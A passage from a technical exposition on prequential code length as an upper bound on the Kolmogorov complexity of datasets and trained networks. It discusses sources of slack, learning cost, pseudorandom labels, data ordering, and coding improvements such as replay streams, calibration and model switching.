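The choice of architecture also made a large difference. On Mastermind, only a transformer without the short-vector restriction did well. On a fourth task, predicting sequences from randomly generated hidden Markov models (sources that switch between unseen states), that transformer did worse than state-space models, which carry a running summary of the sequence instead of looking back over all of it. Training on next-item prediction therefore does not guarantee a short code.

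### GPT-4 on Mastermind

GPT-4 learned from far more text than any of these small models. Elmoznino and colleagues gave it a description of the Mastermind task and a growing number of examples, then recorded the probabilities it gave to the next labels. Its code was much longer than that of a small transformer trained on Mastermind datasets, and also longer than that of a baseline that ignores the guesses and predicts each label from its frequency so far.

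The small transformer had an advantage here too, because it had already been trained on many Mastermind games. The baseline had no such training, so it is more informative that GPT-4 did worse than the baseline. This shows that a learner with an enormous K(T) can still have a long code for a particular dataset. Newer models may do better.

### Learning to learn within the data

A model can also acquire in-context learning from the dataset it is encoding. The bits needed to acquire it then count towards L_preq, as higher early losses, and add nothing to K(T). Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024), in *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, trained a transformer this way on a stream of 100 small tasks. Each task used ten classes of handwritten characters, with labels reassigned at random so that labels from earlier tasks didn't help. The model predicted poorly for about 20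 tasks. After 30, it needed only a few examples of each new task to predict well. When training didn't replay earlier parts of the stream, the model usually failed to acquire in-context learning.

They then compared pretrained and untrained starting points for predicting where photographs were taken, using about 37 million photographs in chronological order. A model that learned everything from the stream located 67% of them correctly, averaged over the whole run. Models with a frozen, pretrained image network located 59% or 70%, depending on the network. These accuracies don't convert directly into bits, but encoding a frozen network with 100 million one-byte weights would add 21.6 bits to the code length per label, averaged over the 37 million labels.

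## Where does the slack in the bound come from?

The slack is the number of bits by which the upper bound, L_preq + K(T) + c, exceeds the true complexity of the dataset. No general method can calculate it for a particular dataset. If the data come from a random source P*, though, comparing the average code length with the average complexity of the data gives the average slack to within K(P*), the length of the shortest description of the source.

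### Entropy and learning cost

Suppose the items are independent draws from P*, and p_k is the model that the learner produces from the first k of them. Its expected log-loss on the next item is

Σ P*(x) log₂ [1/p_k(x)], summing over all possible items x.

Multiplying and dividing by P*(x) inside the logarithm splits this into two sums:

Σ P*(x) log₂ [1/P*(x)] + Σ P*(x) log₂ [P*(x)/p_k(x)] = H(P*) + KL(P*‖p_k).

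The first is the entropy of one item, and the second is the relative entropy between the source and the model. Adding up all n steps and averaging over datasets gives

E[L_preq] = n H(P*) + Σ E[KL(P*‖p_k)], summing over k = 0, …, n − 1.

Qiu and colleagues write the same equation for a model that trains on batches. The entropy term is the same for every learner, and the other term is the extra bits the code needs because the learner's predictions differ from the source. For labels given inputs, H(Y|X) replaces H(P*), and the relative entropy is averaged over the inputs. If the items depend on each other, the entropy of the whole sequence replaces n H(P*), and each relative entropy term compares the learner's prediction with the source's prediction from the same earlier items.

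For example, take a coin that lands heads with probability 7/8. Eight flips have an entropy of 4.35 bits. Encoding them with Laplace's rule takes 5.69 bits on average, and the extra 1.34 bits come from not knowing the probability in advance. For 1,000 flips, the entropy is 544 bits and the extra is about 4.5 bits.

The learning cost compares the learner with the source, whereas prequential regret compares the learner with a model fitted afterwards to the same data. The fitted model also fits chance patterns in that sample, so the regret is larger on average. In classical models that contain the source, the difference approaches half a nat (0.72 bits) per parameter.

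High losses early in training often account for much of the extra code length due to learning. In Blier and Ollivier's best run on CIFAR-10, the loss per label fell below that of the uniform code after about 1,000 labels. The total code became shorter than the uniform code only after about 5,000 labels, because the savings on later labels first had to offset the early excess (the catch-up phenomenon). The code was then about 16.6 kbits long, so the first tenth of the labels took up more than a third of the final 45.3 kbits.

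### The average complexity of the data

For any distribution P over datasets that a program can compute, *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives the theorem

H(P) ≤ E[K(D)] ≤ H(P) + K(P) + c.

The lower limit holds because the shortest programs for different datasets form a prefix code, and no prefix code has an average length below the entropy. The upper limit comes from a program that contains a description of P followed by the arithmetic code for D under P. Its length is K(P) − log₂ P(D) plus a constant, and the average of −log₂ P(D) is the entropy. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves the theorem the same way in a few lines.

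K(P) is the length of the shortest description of the probabilities. For n flips of a coin with a simple bias such as 7/8, that description consists of a short program, the bias and the number n, so K(P) grows only as fast as log n, while the entropy grows in proportion to n. For a simple source, the relative gap between the two limits therefore shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer.

The theorem is about averages, and a single dataset can be much simpler than the average. For example, a fair coin can land heads 10,000 times in a row, and a short program can print that sequence. Such datasets are rare, because the chance of drawing one with K(D) more than m bits below −log₂ P(D) is less than 2^(−m). Each of these datasets has P(D) less than 2^(−m) × 2^(−K(D)), and by Kraft's inequality the terms 2^(−K(D)) sum to at most 1.

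### Adding up the slack

For n independent draws, subtracting the expected complexity from the expected bound removes the entropy and leaves

learning cost + K(T) − K(P*) ≤ expected slack ≤ learning cost + K(T),

give or take a constant. A dataset without separate inputs adds a few dozen bits for the number n.

K(P*), the complexity of the source, appears because the shortest program for the data may need some of the same information that the learner has to learn. If the source is complicated, the shortest program may have to describe it, and then the bits the learner uses to discover it aren't slack. If the source is simple, a short program needs hardly any bits to describe it, so nearly all the bits used for learning are slack.

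Building knowledge into the learner moves bits from the learning cost to K(T). A learner that contains P* and always predicts with it has no learning cost, but its description must be at least K(P*) bits long, up to an additive constant. The slack in its bound can still be close to zero.

For CIFAR-10, P* would have to describe how human annotators label photographs. The shortest description of that could easily be longer than the whole 45.3-kbit code. The lower limit on the slack would then be negative, which is uninformative because the slack can't be below zero. The slack could be anywhere from almost nothing to the learning cost plus K(T).

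### Why the entropy does not count as slack

The entropy cancels because any program that prints the dataset has to specify the particular items that occurred. It doesn't cancel when the same file is used to measure the size of the trained model. The file also describes the model, because the receiver ends up with the final model as well as the data. Qiu and colleagues point out that the exact training items don't matter here, since other draws from the same source would do. The entropy is then unnecessary code length, and it keeps accumulating after the model has stopped learning.

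The transformers had 100 million parameters and were trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. Their weights take up 3.2 billion bits at 32 bits each, and the prequential code was longer than that, so it did not compress the model. It can still compress the data well. One of the datasets was web text with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and storing 2 billion such tokens uncompressed takes about 31 billion bits.

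### The learning cost in small statistical models

In small models there is a standard formula for the learning cost. Suppose a model has one parameter, such as the bias of a coin, and the source is a member of the model. After k items, the learner's estimate of the parameter has a random error with a variance proportional to 1/k. For small errors, KL(P*‖p_k) is proportional to the square of the error. The remaining constants cancel, which gives an average of 1/(2k) nats for the next item. Summing over k from 1 to n gives about ½ ln n nats, or ½ log₂ n bits. For d parameters the learning cost is

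(d/2) log₂ n bits,

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. For 1,000 coin flips the formula gives 5.0 bits, against the 4.5 bits for Laplace's rule. A million flips would add only another five.

A two-part code uses about as many bits to send the parameters themselves.

### When the model is wrong

The formula assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the source. Grünwald and de Rooij studied what happens otherwise, for codes that predict each item with the single member of the model that best fits the past. These are called maximum-likelihood plug-in codes. They measured the redundancy, which is the average number of extra bits compared with the best fixed member of the model. For a large class of one-parameter models, it is

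½ × (variance of the data / variance under the best member) × log₂ n bits,

plus a bounded term. The ratio appears because the data determine how much the estimate fluctuates, while the model determines how many bits a given error adds. If the model is right, the two variances are equal and the classical formula returns.

A Poisson model of counts has a variance equal to its mean. If the counts have a mean of 4 but a variance of 12, the plug-in code's redundancy after 1,000 items is about 15 bits instead of 5. Bayesian and two-part codes stay at about 5 bits on the same data. The ratio of the data's variance to the model's can also be below 1. In Grünwald and de Rooij's example, every count is exactly 4, so the estimate is correct after the first item and the redundancy stops growing.

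However, the redundancy leaves out the bits lost because even the best distribution in the model is wrong. Suppose the source always produces the number 4 and the model is the Poisson family. The best member, with mean 4, gives the number 4 a probability of 0.195, so each item takes 2.36 bits to encode. The code for 1,000 items is about 2,360 bits long, although the entropy of the source is zero. The excess code length of a wrong model, relative to the source, therefore includes a part that grows in proportion to the number of items, n.

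The variance ratio can also distort comparisons between models. A geometric distribution with mean 4 has a variance of 20. If the data are Poisson with mean 4, the Poisson code has a redundancy of about 5 bits after 1,000 items, but the geometric code has only about 1, which gives the wrong model a small advantage. Its worse fit outweighs this advantage as the data accumulate. Grünwald and de Rooij ran experiments on choosing between the two families and found that the error rate fell more slowly with plug-in codes than with other codes.

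Bayesian codes avoid the problem because they average the predictions of many members of the model, and the average need not be a member. Grünwald and de Rooij conjecture that no method that always predicts with a single member can avoid the problem in general. This conjecture is relevant to deep learning because a trained neural network normally predicts with one setting of its weights. However, their theorem covers only models with one parameter.

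### Neural networks and the classical formula

For a million weights and 50,000 labels, the formula gives 7.8 Mbits, more than a hundred times the length of Blier and Ollivier's entire CIFAR-10 code. They list the conditions that the formula needs and note that deep networks usually satisfy none of them:

- The source must be a member of the model. Nobody expects any setting of a network's weights to reproduce exactly how people label photographs.
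- Different parameters must define different predictions. In a network, one can swap two hidden units along with their connections without changing any output, so a layer of 200 units has 200! equivalent arrangements.
- The model must really have d effective dimensions. For one small network on MNIST, adjusting the weights along 290 random directions was enough to reach 90% accuracy.
- The Bayesian version of the code needs a suitable prior. Networks have only rough counterparts of one, such as random initial weights and a penalty on large weights.

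The prequential version also assumes the learner uses the best-fitting parameters at every step. Blier and Ollivier instead regularised their networks with methods such as early stopping and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

For comparison, *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) considers an ideal learner, a Bayesian predictor that averages the predictions of all programs of a certain length, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. If the source's shortest description is C bits long, and C is no greater than that length, at least a fraction 2^(−C) of the programs behave like the source. The average prediction therefore gives the labels at least 2^(−C) times the probability that the source gives them, so the learning cost is at most C bits, however large the dataset. The bound holds for any inputs, including ones that are not independent.

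No computer can run this predictor, because some programs never halt. Bushnaq also analyses a version limited to programs that stay within fixed time and memory, a set that may not include the source. The extra code length due to learning is then at most the length of any program in the set plus that program's total relative entropy from the source. It can therefore stay small if a short program in the set predicts nearly as well as the source. Bushnaq expects that for some problems no such program exists.

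### Truly random labels

Random labels are a useful test because we know their complexity almost exactly. There are too few short programs to print more than a tiny fraction of the possible labellings. If someone assigns ten classes to 50,000 images by rolling a ten-sided die, the complexity of the labels given the images is almost certainly within about 20 bits of the uniform code's 166,096 bits.

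The entropy is 166 kbits. A learner that always assigns probability 1/10 to every class uses no extra bits for learning, so the slack consists of the learner's short description and a few other bits.

A learner that finds false patterns in random labels needs more bits to encode them than uniform guessing would. Suppose a network gives one of ten classes a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/18. The favoured class is correct a tenth of the time, so the average loss is 3.85 bits per label instead of 3.32. Over 50,000 labels, this adds about 27 kbits of slack to the bound.

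### Pseudorandom labels

Suppose a pseudorandom generator produces the labels from a random 256-bit seed. K(Y|X) is then tiny, but a feasible learner still needs about 166 kbits to encode them, so nearly all of the code length is slack.

Finzi and colleagues prove this for binary strings. Their theorem concerns a secure generator that stretches k random bits into n bits. The expected code length of the output under any model that runs in polynomial time is more than

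n − 2 − n ε(k) bits.

Here ε(k) is the largest difference, across all feasible tests, between the rates at which the generator's output and truly random strings pass. For a secure generator, ε(k) shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in k.

The proof turns a good compressor into a test for randomness:

1. Take any feasible model, and for each whole number t, test whether the model can encode a string in n − t bits or fewer.
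2. The model gives each string that passes a probability of at least 2^(−(n−t)). These probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can pass, and a truly random string passes with probability at most 2^(−t).
3. The generator's output passes with probability at most 2^(−t) + ε(k), because otherwise the test would tell it apart from random strings.
4. Adding these probabilities over t = 1, …, n gives an upper limit on the expected saving, which is 1 + n ε(k) bits.

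A prequential learner whose training takes polynomial time is one of these models, because multiplying its one-step predictions gives a probability for the whole string. The same holds for ten-class labels, with 166,096 bits in place of n.

The theorem depends on the existence of secure generators, a standard but unproved conjecture in cryptography. It also describes what happens as the seed gets longer, so it doesn't give an exact figure for a 256-bit seed.

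A learner with unlimited time would avoid this problem by running the generator on all 2^256 seeds and discarding those that disagree with the labels so far. Each label rules out about nine tenths of the remaining seeds, so after about 77 labels usually only one seed is left, and the remaining labels take no bits. The learning cost would be zero, since the 256 bits used in total are exactly the entropy of the seed. The slack of a feasible learner is therefore due to its limited computing time, since the labels contain enough information to identify the seed.

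The entropy can also be zero when the data are complex. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a distribution that gives probability 1 to a single complex string. Its entropy is zero, but the string still needs a long program, and so does the distribution, because anyone who has the distribution can find the string. The equivalent for image labels is a table that someone fills in once with die rolls and then uses to label the images. The table below compares the three cases for a learner that predicts 1/10 for every class, which is about the best that any feasible learner can do:

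| Source of the 50,000 labels | Entropy | Learning cost | Complexity given the images | Slack, excluding K(T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh die rolls | 166 kbits | 0 | about 166 kbits | about 0 |
| Fixed table filled in with die rolls | 0 | 166 kbits | about 166 kbits | about 0 |
| Generator with a random 256-bit seed | 256 bits | almost 166 kbits | at most 256 bits plus the generator | almost 166 kbits |

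The code length is the same in all three rows. The second and third rows have almost the same learning cost, but it is slack only in the third, where K(P*) is just the length of a short program for the generator. For the table in the second row, K(P*) is at least about 166 kbits.

### The order of the data

A prequential code encodes the items in a particular order, and K(D) for an ordered list includes the information in that order. If only the unordered collection matters, the code may use up to log₂ n! more bits than necessary. For large n, this maximum is about log₂ n − 1.44 bits per item, or 18.5 bits per item for a million items.

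When the items in a dataset are short, most of the code length can be wasted on their order. A random list of a million different eight-digit numbers takes 26.6 Mbits, while the same numbers as an unordered set take 8.1 Mbits, so the order accounts for more than two thirds of the list. For a million documents of several thousand bits each, the order adds only 18.5 bits per document. A code for labels given inputs wastes no bits on order, because the receiver already has the inputs in order and each label belongs to a specific input.

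Grünwald and de Rooij report that Rissanen suggested encoding unordered data in whichever order gives the shortest code. This needs no extra bits if the receiver only wants the set. However, trying all n! orders is feasible only for very small datasets.

A network's code length varies from one shuffle to another even for a fixed list, so *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* recommends using the same order, or averaging over several, when comparing code lengths.

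The order can have a much larger effect when one part of the data is easy to compute from another but hard to compute in reverse. Suppose a dataset contains pairs of large primes with their products. Once a learner has seen the two primes, it can multiply them and encode the product in almost no bits. If the product comes first, it determines the primes, but a learner that can't factor large numbers still needs many more bits to encode them.

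The Kolmogorov complexity of x and y together is nearly the same whichever is coded first, because K(x) + K(y|x) and K(y) + K(x|y) differ by only a small term. The extra bits that a model needs in one order are therefore slack. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a gap exists for feasible models if one-way permutations exist. These are reversible functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

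They also found gaps when they trained transformers on eight steps of rule 30, the cellular automaton that no model could learn to predict over 48 steps. The models reached the entropy when they predicted the final row from the starting row, but not when they predicted the starting row from the final row. With chess games, the loss was higher when the final position came before the moves than when it came after them, unless the computing budget was small.

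### Why no general method can calculate the slack

L_preq is easy to compute, and so is the length of any particular program for the learner. But no program can calculate the slack for every dataset, because subtracting the slack from the bound would give K(D), which is uncomputable. Running every possible program for longer and longer would eventually find the shortest one that prints the dataset. However, some shorter programs may still be running when it is found, and no general method can determine whether they will ever print the dataset.

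A similar limit applies to proofs about single datasets. *Algorithmic information theory* shows that any sound formal system can prove the randomness of only finitely many strings. Because of Chaitin's theorem, nobody can prove that Blier and Ollivier's 45.3-kbit code has less than about 40 kbits of slack, even if it has almost none.

It is easier to show that a bound has slack than to show that it has none, because any shorter program proves it. Bornschein, Li and Hutter's later code for the CIFAR-10 labels takes about 32 kbits, so if their learner's description is no longer than Blier and Ollivier's, the earlier code had at least 13 kbits of slack.

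Researchers can also estimate the learning cost, using a stand-in for the entropy they don't know. The excess description length in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* uses the final model's test loss. This is on average the entropy plus the final model's own relative entropy from the source, so

expected learning cost = expected excess description length + n × E[KL(P*‖final model)].

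The estimate is therefore too low on average unless the final model matches the source. Surplus description length can instead subtract the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could reach. This comes closer but still leaves out the error that remains when no setting matches the source.

Both measures are about zero for die rolls if the network learns to give every class a probability of 1/10, because its loss never improves. The loss doesn't improve on the generator's labels either, so their excess description length is also about zero, although their learning cost is almost 166 kbits.

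## How much of the slack can better coding remove?

No code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the data, so better coding can only reduce the extra bits used while learning the source. Some of these are unavoidable because the learner needs data to find out about the source. Van Erven and colleagues explain that in standard problems with a fixed number of parameters, the worst-case number of extra bits grows as log n for even the best method. A better code can remove only the excess over this minimum. With neural networks, much of the excess comes from predicting with a network that hasn't been trained on the latest data, or with one that is too confident given how little data it has seen.

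### Retraining more often

Suppose a network trained on k items has a loss c/k bits per item above a fixed floor. If the learner retrains after every item, the excess adds up to c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), or about c ln n bits. If it retrains each time the dataset doubles, the network trained on t items encodes the next t items with an excess of c/t bits each, so every block adds c bits. There are log₂ n blocks, so the total excess is c log₂ n bits, which is 44% more than c ln n.

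The same argument works for any growth ratio r. The network trained on t items encodes the next (r − 1)t, so each block adds (r − 1)c bits, and there are ln n / ln r blocks. Compared with retraining after every item, the excess is larger by a factor of

(r − 1) / ln r.

When the excess falls more slowly than 1/k, an old network is not so far behind a new one, and the penalty is smaller. For an excess of c/√k, the factor is (√r + 1)/2. This table applies both formulas to 50,000 labels, with the first network trained on ten:

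| Growth ratio r | Networks to train | Images in all the training sets | Extra excess if it falls as 1/k | Extra excess if it falls as 1/√k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 82,000 | 44% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 21 | 100,000 | 23% | 11% |
| 1.25 | 39 | 241,000 | 12% | 6% |
| 1.1 | 90 | 531,000 | 5% | 2% |

Reducing the ratio from 2 to 1.5 halves the penalty and requires about a fifth more training, but each improvement after that requires much more additional training. Yang and colleagues use 40 blocks, which would correspond to a ratio of about 1.25 on this dataset if their first block had ten labels.

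These percentages apply only to the excess, not the whole code length. If all 45.3 kbits of Blier and Ollivier's CIFAR-10 code were excess, retraining after every label would save about 14 kbits if the excess fell as 1/k and about 8 kbits if it fell as 1/√k. The real saving is probably smaller, because part of the code length is entropy.

Starting each network from the previous one's weights reduces the compute needed for a fine schedule, but it can harm the result. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026) compares two ways of continuing training on a growing dataset. It finds that the better one depends on the task and recommends a small trial of both before the main run.

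### Replay streams

Bornschein, Li and Hutter keep one network and train it continuously. After each new batch of images, the network trains on that batch and also on earlier images, a technique called replay. Large datasets don't fit in a computer's memory, and fetching random images from disk is slow. Their solution is a set of replay streams, which are pointers that each read the dataset from disk in its original order. With K streams, the learner does the following for each new batch:

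1. It predicts the labels using a running average of the network's recent weights, and adds the log-loss to the total.
2. It adjusts the network's temperature by one gradient step on those same predictions.
3. It trains the network on the new batch.
4. It reads the next batch from each of the K streams and trains on those too.
5. It sends each stream back to the start of the dataset with probability 1/t, where t is the number of batches so far.

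The resets give every earlier batch the same chance of replay. Suppose a stream is equally likely to be at any of the first t − 1 batches. After one step forward, it is equally likely to be at any of batches 2 to t. Resetting it to batch 1 with probability 1/t then gives each of the first t batches a probability of 1/t.

A receiver can follow all five steps because it decodes the new labels before the network or the temperature changes, and a shared seed determines the resets. The result is an exact prequential code with very small blocks. Batches contained 32 images for MNIST, up to 128 for CIFAR-10 and 512 for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

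The number of streams corresponds to the number of epochs. With 50 streams on CIFAR-10, the network processes 2.55 million images during training. Blier and Ollivier's thirteen networks would process 4.1 million in total if each trained for 50 epochs, and the last one would still encode more than 9,000 labels without any update.

The code lengths for the replay streams are between a quarter and a third shorter than the earlier block-wise ones. The block-wise code for ImageNet comes from a 2020 paper that Bornschein wrote with other colleagues, and compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the best run:

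| Dataset and network | Block-wise code | Replay streams | Compute, replay streams | Compute, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 4.1 kbits | 3.0 kbits | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-type network | 45.3 kbits | 31.9 kbits | 5.9 × 10¹⁵ | 8.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4.79 Mbits | 3.19 Mbits | 8.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |

A prequential run therefore takes about as much computation as one ordinary training run of the same network. With manually tuned settings and almost five times the compute, the ImageNet code length fell further, to 2.78 Mbits.

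To compare the methods at equal compute, Bornschein and colleagues ran 250 experiments per method (100 on ImageNet) with randomly chosen settings. Replay streams gave the shortest code over most of the range of compute budgets, except on CIFAR-100 with very large budgets, where block-wise training from scratch did better. They suspect that replay did worse there because of a weakness that appears whenever a network continues training from old weights, and they know of no reliable remedy.

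More replay can also lengthen the code, as it did on ImageNet when there were too many streams. Limiting replay to a small store of images in memory also substantially worsened results. For shuffled data, near-uniform replay worked best, and favouring recent images with an exponentially decaying probability made the code much longer.

### Forward calibration and changes to the network

Step 2 is forward calibration, which corrects the overconfidence of a network trained on little data by scaling all its scores by one number. This does not change which class the network ranks first. The step needs almost no extra computation because it reuses the predictions from step 1. It also needs no held-out labels, unlike the block-wise version.

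Bornschein and colleagues measured its contribution separately from those of two other techniques. Label smoothing trains the network towards targets that leave a little probability for the wrong classes. Weight standardisation rescales the weights of each convolutional filter to have the same mean and spread. These are their code lengths, converted from nats to kbits:

| Added to the baseline with replay streams | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
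|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 | 149.2 | 3,361 |
| Forward calibration | 45.9 | 145.3 | 3,275 |
| Label smoothing | 46.3 | 148.3 | 3,289 |
| Weight standardisation | 38.1 | 134.3 | – |
| All of these | 33.6 | 128.5 | 3,188 |

The baseline needed 46.7 kbits for CIFAR-10, slightly more than Blier and Ollivier's block-wise code, so replay alone can't explain the improvement on their result. Weight standardisation, which changes the network rather than the coding schedule, saved 8.6 kbits by itself. Together the techniques saved about 13 kbits, 3 more than the sum of their separate savings.

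Each technique also lengthens the description of the learner. Forward calibration saves 0.87 kbits (108 bytes) on CIFAR-10, and the extra code it requires could easily be that long. On ImageNet it saves about 11 kB, far more than a few lines of code. Choosing the best of 250 random settings adds only 8 bits to the description.

### Switching between models

A learner can also avoid some of the early losses by using different networks at different dataset sizes. Because of these losses, the total code of Blier and Ollivier's best network was longer than the uniform code for the first 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

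Van Erven and colleagues designed a code that switches from one model to another partway through the data. A switch sequence lists which model to use first, when to change, and which model to change to. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a prior π over these sequences, and sending a particular sequence s then costs −log₂ π(s) bits. The total code length is

−log₂ π(s) + the log-loss of each item under the model that s selects for it.

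One concrete prior gives a sequence with no switches a probability of 1/2 and halves this for each switch. It gives model number j a probability of 1/(j(j + 1)), and a first switch after t items a probability of 1/(t(t + 1)). For the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, it is best to start with the model that uses one previous character and switch to the two-character model after about 100,000 characters. Encoding the number of switches then takes 2 bits, the two models take 1 and 2.6 bits, and the switching time takes 33.2 bits, for a total of 39 bits. Switching saves about 40,000 bits by the time the second model's own code would have caught up with the first model's.

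The bits needed to encode a switch matter more for short datasets. If learners A and B have losses of 0.2 + 1/k and 0.1 + 10/k bits on item k, each encodes 633 items in 133.6 bits. Using A for the first 90 items and B for the rest saves 36.7 bits, but encoding the switch sequence under the same prior takes 18.6 bits, so the total falls only to 115.5 bits.

In the version that van Erven and colleagues analyse, the sender and receiver average the probabilities from all possible switch sequences, weighted by the prior π, so the sender doesn't have to choose one. This average is at least π(s) times the probability under any sequence s, so the code is never longer than the log-loss of the best sequence s plus log 1/π(s). There are far too many sequences to list, but an algorithm that keeps two running weights per model computes the average in time proportional to the number of models times the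 number of items. For neural networks, most of the computation goes into training the candidates.

If the best plan switches only about log n times among a moderate number of models, the code length needed to encode all the switches grows as (log n)². This is negligible in problems where the extra code length from learning grows as a power of n, such as estimating a smooth density with a histogram, where the best number of bins keeps increasing with the data. The switch code's extra length from learning then grows as n^(1/3), which is the best possible worst-case rate. With ordinary Bayesian averaging over the number of bins, it appears to be larger by a factor of (log n)^(2/3), although van Erven and colleagues have not formally proved this. They attribute the extra factor to a new round of the catch-up phenomenon each time the data justify more bins.

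With a fixed number of parameters, the extra bits needed for switching and the unavoidable extra bits needed for learning both grow as log n, so the advantage of switching is less certain. But with the prior above, the switch code is at most one bit longer than the code from Bayesian averaging, whatever the data. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* adds that, when comparing two models, the switch code eventually selects the right one and predicts almost as well as any method can.

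Blier and Ollivier applied switching to neural networks. For each block, they chose among the uniform code, a small convolutional network and a 13-layer network trained in either of two ways. Switching shortened the code for the CIFAR-10 labels from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits. With a flat prior over the four options, encoding the choices for all thirteen blocks would add 26 bits. On MNIST, switching shortened the code only from 4.10 to 4.05 kbits.

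The self-switch variant, which uses a single network with up to ten stopping times, took 34.9 kbits, only 0.3 kbits more than switching between different networks. In the early blocks, the sender can choose a network that has barely trained and so is not yet overconfident. Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding overfitting on small training sets, and a single architecture is enough to do that.

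The final network's test accuracy was 93.3% with or without switching. Switching shortened the code by 24% entirely through better predictions earlier in the sequence, so a difference of this size between two published code lengths does not necessarily mean that one of the final networks is better.

Switching and calibration partly fix the same problem, since both limit the extra code length caused by overconfident early predictions. Applying switching to the 31.9-kbit replay code would therefore probably save much less than 10.7 kbits.

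### Attention over recent examples

Gradient descent needs many small steps to learn a new pattern, which is a drawback when the data keep changing. Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki combine gradient descent with a transformer that takes the latest examples and their labels as input. The network can use a new label as soon as it arrives, while gradient training continues to improve the weights.

In their main design, each image enters the transformer as one token, and its label goes only into the information that later tokens can look up. A mask stops the network from using an image's own label to predict it. The network stores this information for the last few hundred or thousand examples, and each replay stream has its own store, so replayed examples also appear in their original context.

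On the stream of 37 million photographs, replay streams alone had located about 37% correctly with networks that learned everything from the stream, compared with 67% for the new method. The version with a frozen, pretrained ResNet reached 59%, and further tests on it measured what each part contributes:

- Without attention to earlier examples, accuracy fell to 19%.
- With attention to earlier labels but no images, it was 18%.
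- Increasing the number of visible examples helped up to about 512.
- Gradient training still improved the predictions after 10 million photographs.

Guessing that a photograph has the same location as the previous one is right 12% of the time, so neighbouring photographs share information. A model without access to recent labels can't use this information. On a shuffled dataset such as CIFAR-10, the latest examples are no more informative than any others, so these gains probably wouldn't carry over.

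Bornschein, Li and Hutter report a total code length of 1.33 billion nats for their earlier run on the same photographs. This looks like a misprint, because it works out to 52 bits per photograph, while a uniform guess among a million places takes only 20 bits.

Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki also replaced batch normalisation in the image network. Batch normalisation uses averages over a whole batch, so the prediction for one photograph could depend on later ones. A receiver who already has all the photographs could reproduce those predictions, but someone forecasting in real time could not.

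*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) combines the same two kinds of learning in pretrained models. It fine-tunes models that also learn from examples in their context, and uses one-step-ahead losses to choose the training settings when data are scarce. It reports results on held-out test sets instead of code lengths, so it doesn't show how many bits the combination saves.

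### Savings that lengthen the learner

A finer schedule changes one number in the training script, and replay streams, self-switch or weight standardisation add a few lines. These changes tighten the bound if they save more bits than the added code takes up, which they do on all but the smallest datasets.

Pretrained weights are different, because they move what the network has learned into K(T). This exchange is clearest when the pretraining data come from a known random source. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) trains a small transformer on 1.28 million artificial tasks, each with 32 examples and a numerical label to predict. On new tasks from the same source, the transformer's code is 0.025 bits per label, or less than one bit per task, longer than that of the ideal Bayesian predictor, which knows how the tasks are generated but not which one it faces.

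Storing the transformer's 104,194 weights at 16 bits each takes 1.67 Mbits, far more than they could save on a single task. But a program could regenerate the weights instead, as with the models that Elmoznino and colleagues trained on artificial data.

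## Does the code length also bound the complexity of the trained network?

After decoding the last label, the receiver has the whole dataset and the learner, so one more training run produces the sender's final network. The sender doesn't need to transmit anything extra. The message therefore describes the network as well as the labels. If W stands for the network's final weights,

K(W|X) ≤ L_preq(Y|X;T) + K(T) + c.

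The proof is the same as for the labels, except that the program ends by running the learner on the complete dataset and printing the weights. K(T) must then be the length of a program that outputs weights as well as predictions, but in practice the same training script does both. For a language model, which has no separate inputs, the left side is K(W).

This bound does not include the number of weights, and *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) explains why it needn't. An untrained network takes very few bits to describe, because its architecture and a random seed determine every weight, and any information it gains in training comes from the training data. Someone who has the CIFAR-10 images could therefore use 45.3 kbits and Blier and Ollivier's training script to rebuild the network they trained.

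However, the bound can be very loose, because the message also has to specify every training label. Suppose someone labels the 50,000 images by rolling a ten-sided die. One learner ends with a network that gives every class a probability of 1/10, which takes a few lines to describe. Another learner guesses uniformly while the labels arrive, then trains on them repeatedly until its network has memorised them. That network can't have a description much shorter than the labels. Both learners have a code length of about 166 kbits, which is close to the second network's complexity but far more than the first's.

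For some purposes, researchers want a joint code. In their work on compositionality, Elmoznino and colleagues measure how simply a language describes a set of objects. They need the complexity of the rule that turns sentences into objects plus the bits that correct the rule's errors, and the prequential code covers both. They trained pairs of artificial agents to communicate about objects. In some runs, they periodically reset the agents' parameters and pretrained them on the previous generation's sentences, which led to languages with a much shorter code.

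### Subtracting the bits for the data

To isolate the network, researchers usually subtract the hindsight code length, which is the code length of the training data under the final model:

L_preq − Σ −log₂ p_W(yᵢ | xᵢ).

This is the prequential regret, the area between the training loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. Blier and Ollivier interpreted it as the amount of information the trained parameters contain about the data, since it compares a receiver who lacks the parameters with one who has them. Finzi and colleagues take the method from *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (2020), and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses the area above the asymptotic loss in the same way. With the die-rolled labels, the subtraction correctly gives about 0 for the uniform network and 166 kbits for the one that memorised everything.

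The argument for subtracting comes from a property of Kolmogorov complexity called symmetry of information. For data D and a model W, and ignoring small terms,

K(W) = K(D,W) − K(D|W).

Neither term on the right is computable, so researchers replace K(D,W) with the prequential code length and K(D|W) with the hindsight code length. Both replacements are upper bounds. If the first is too long by a bits and the second by b bits, their difference is K(W) + a − b. This is less than K(W) whenever b is larger than a, so the difference may not be an upper bound on K(W).

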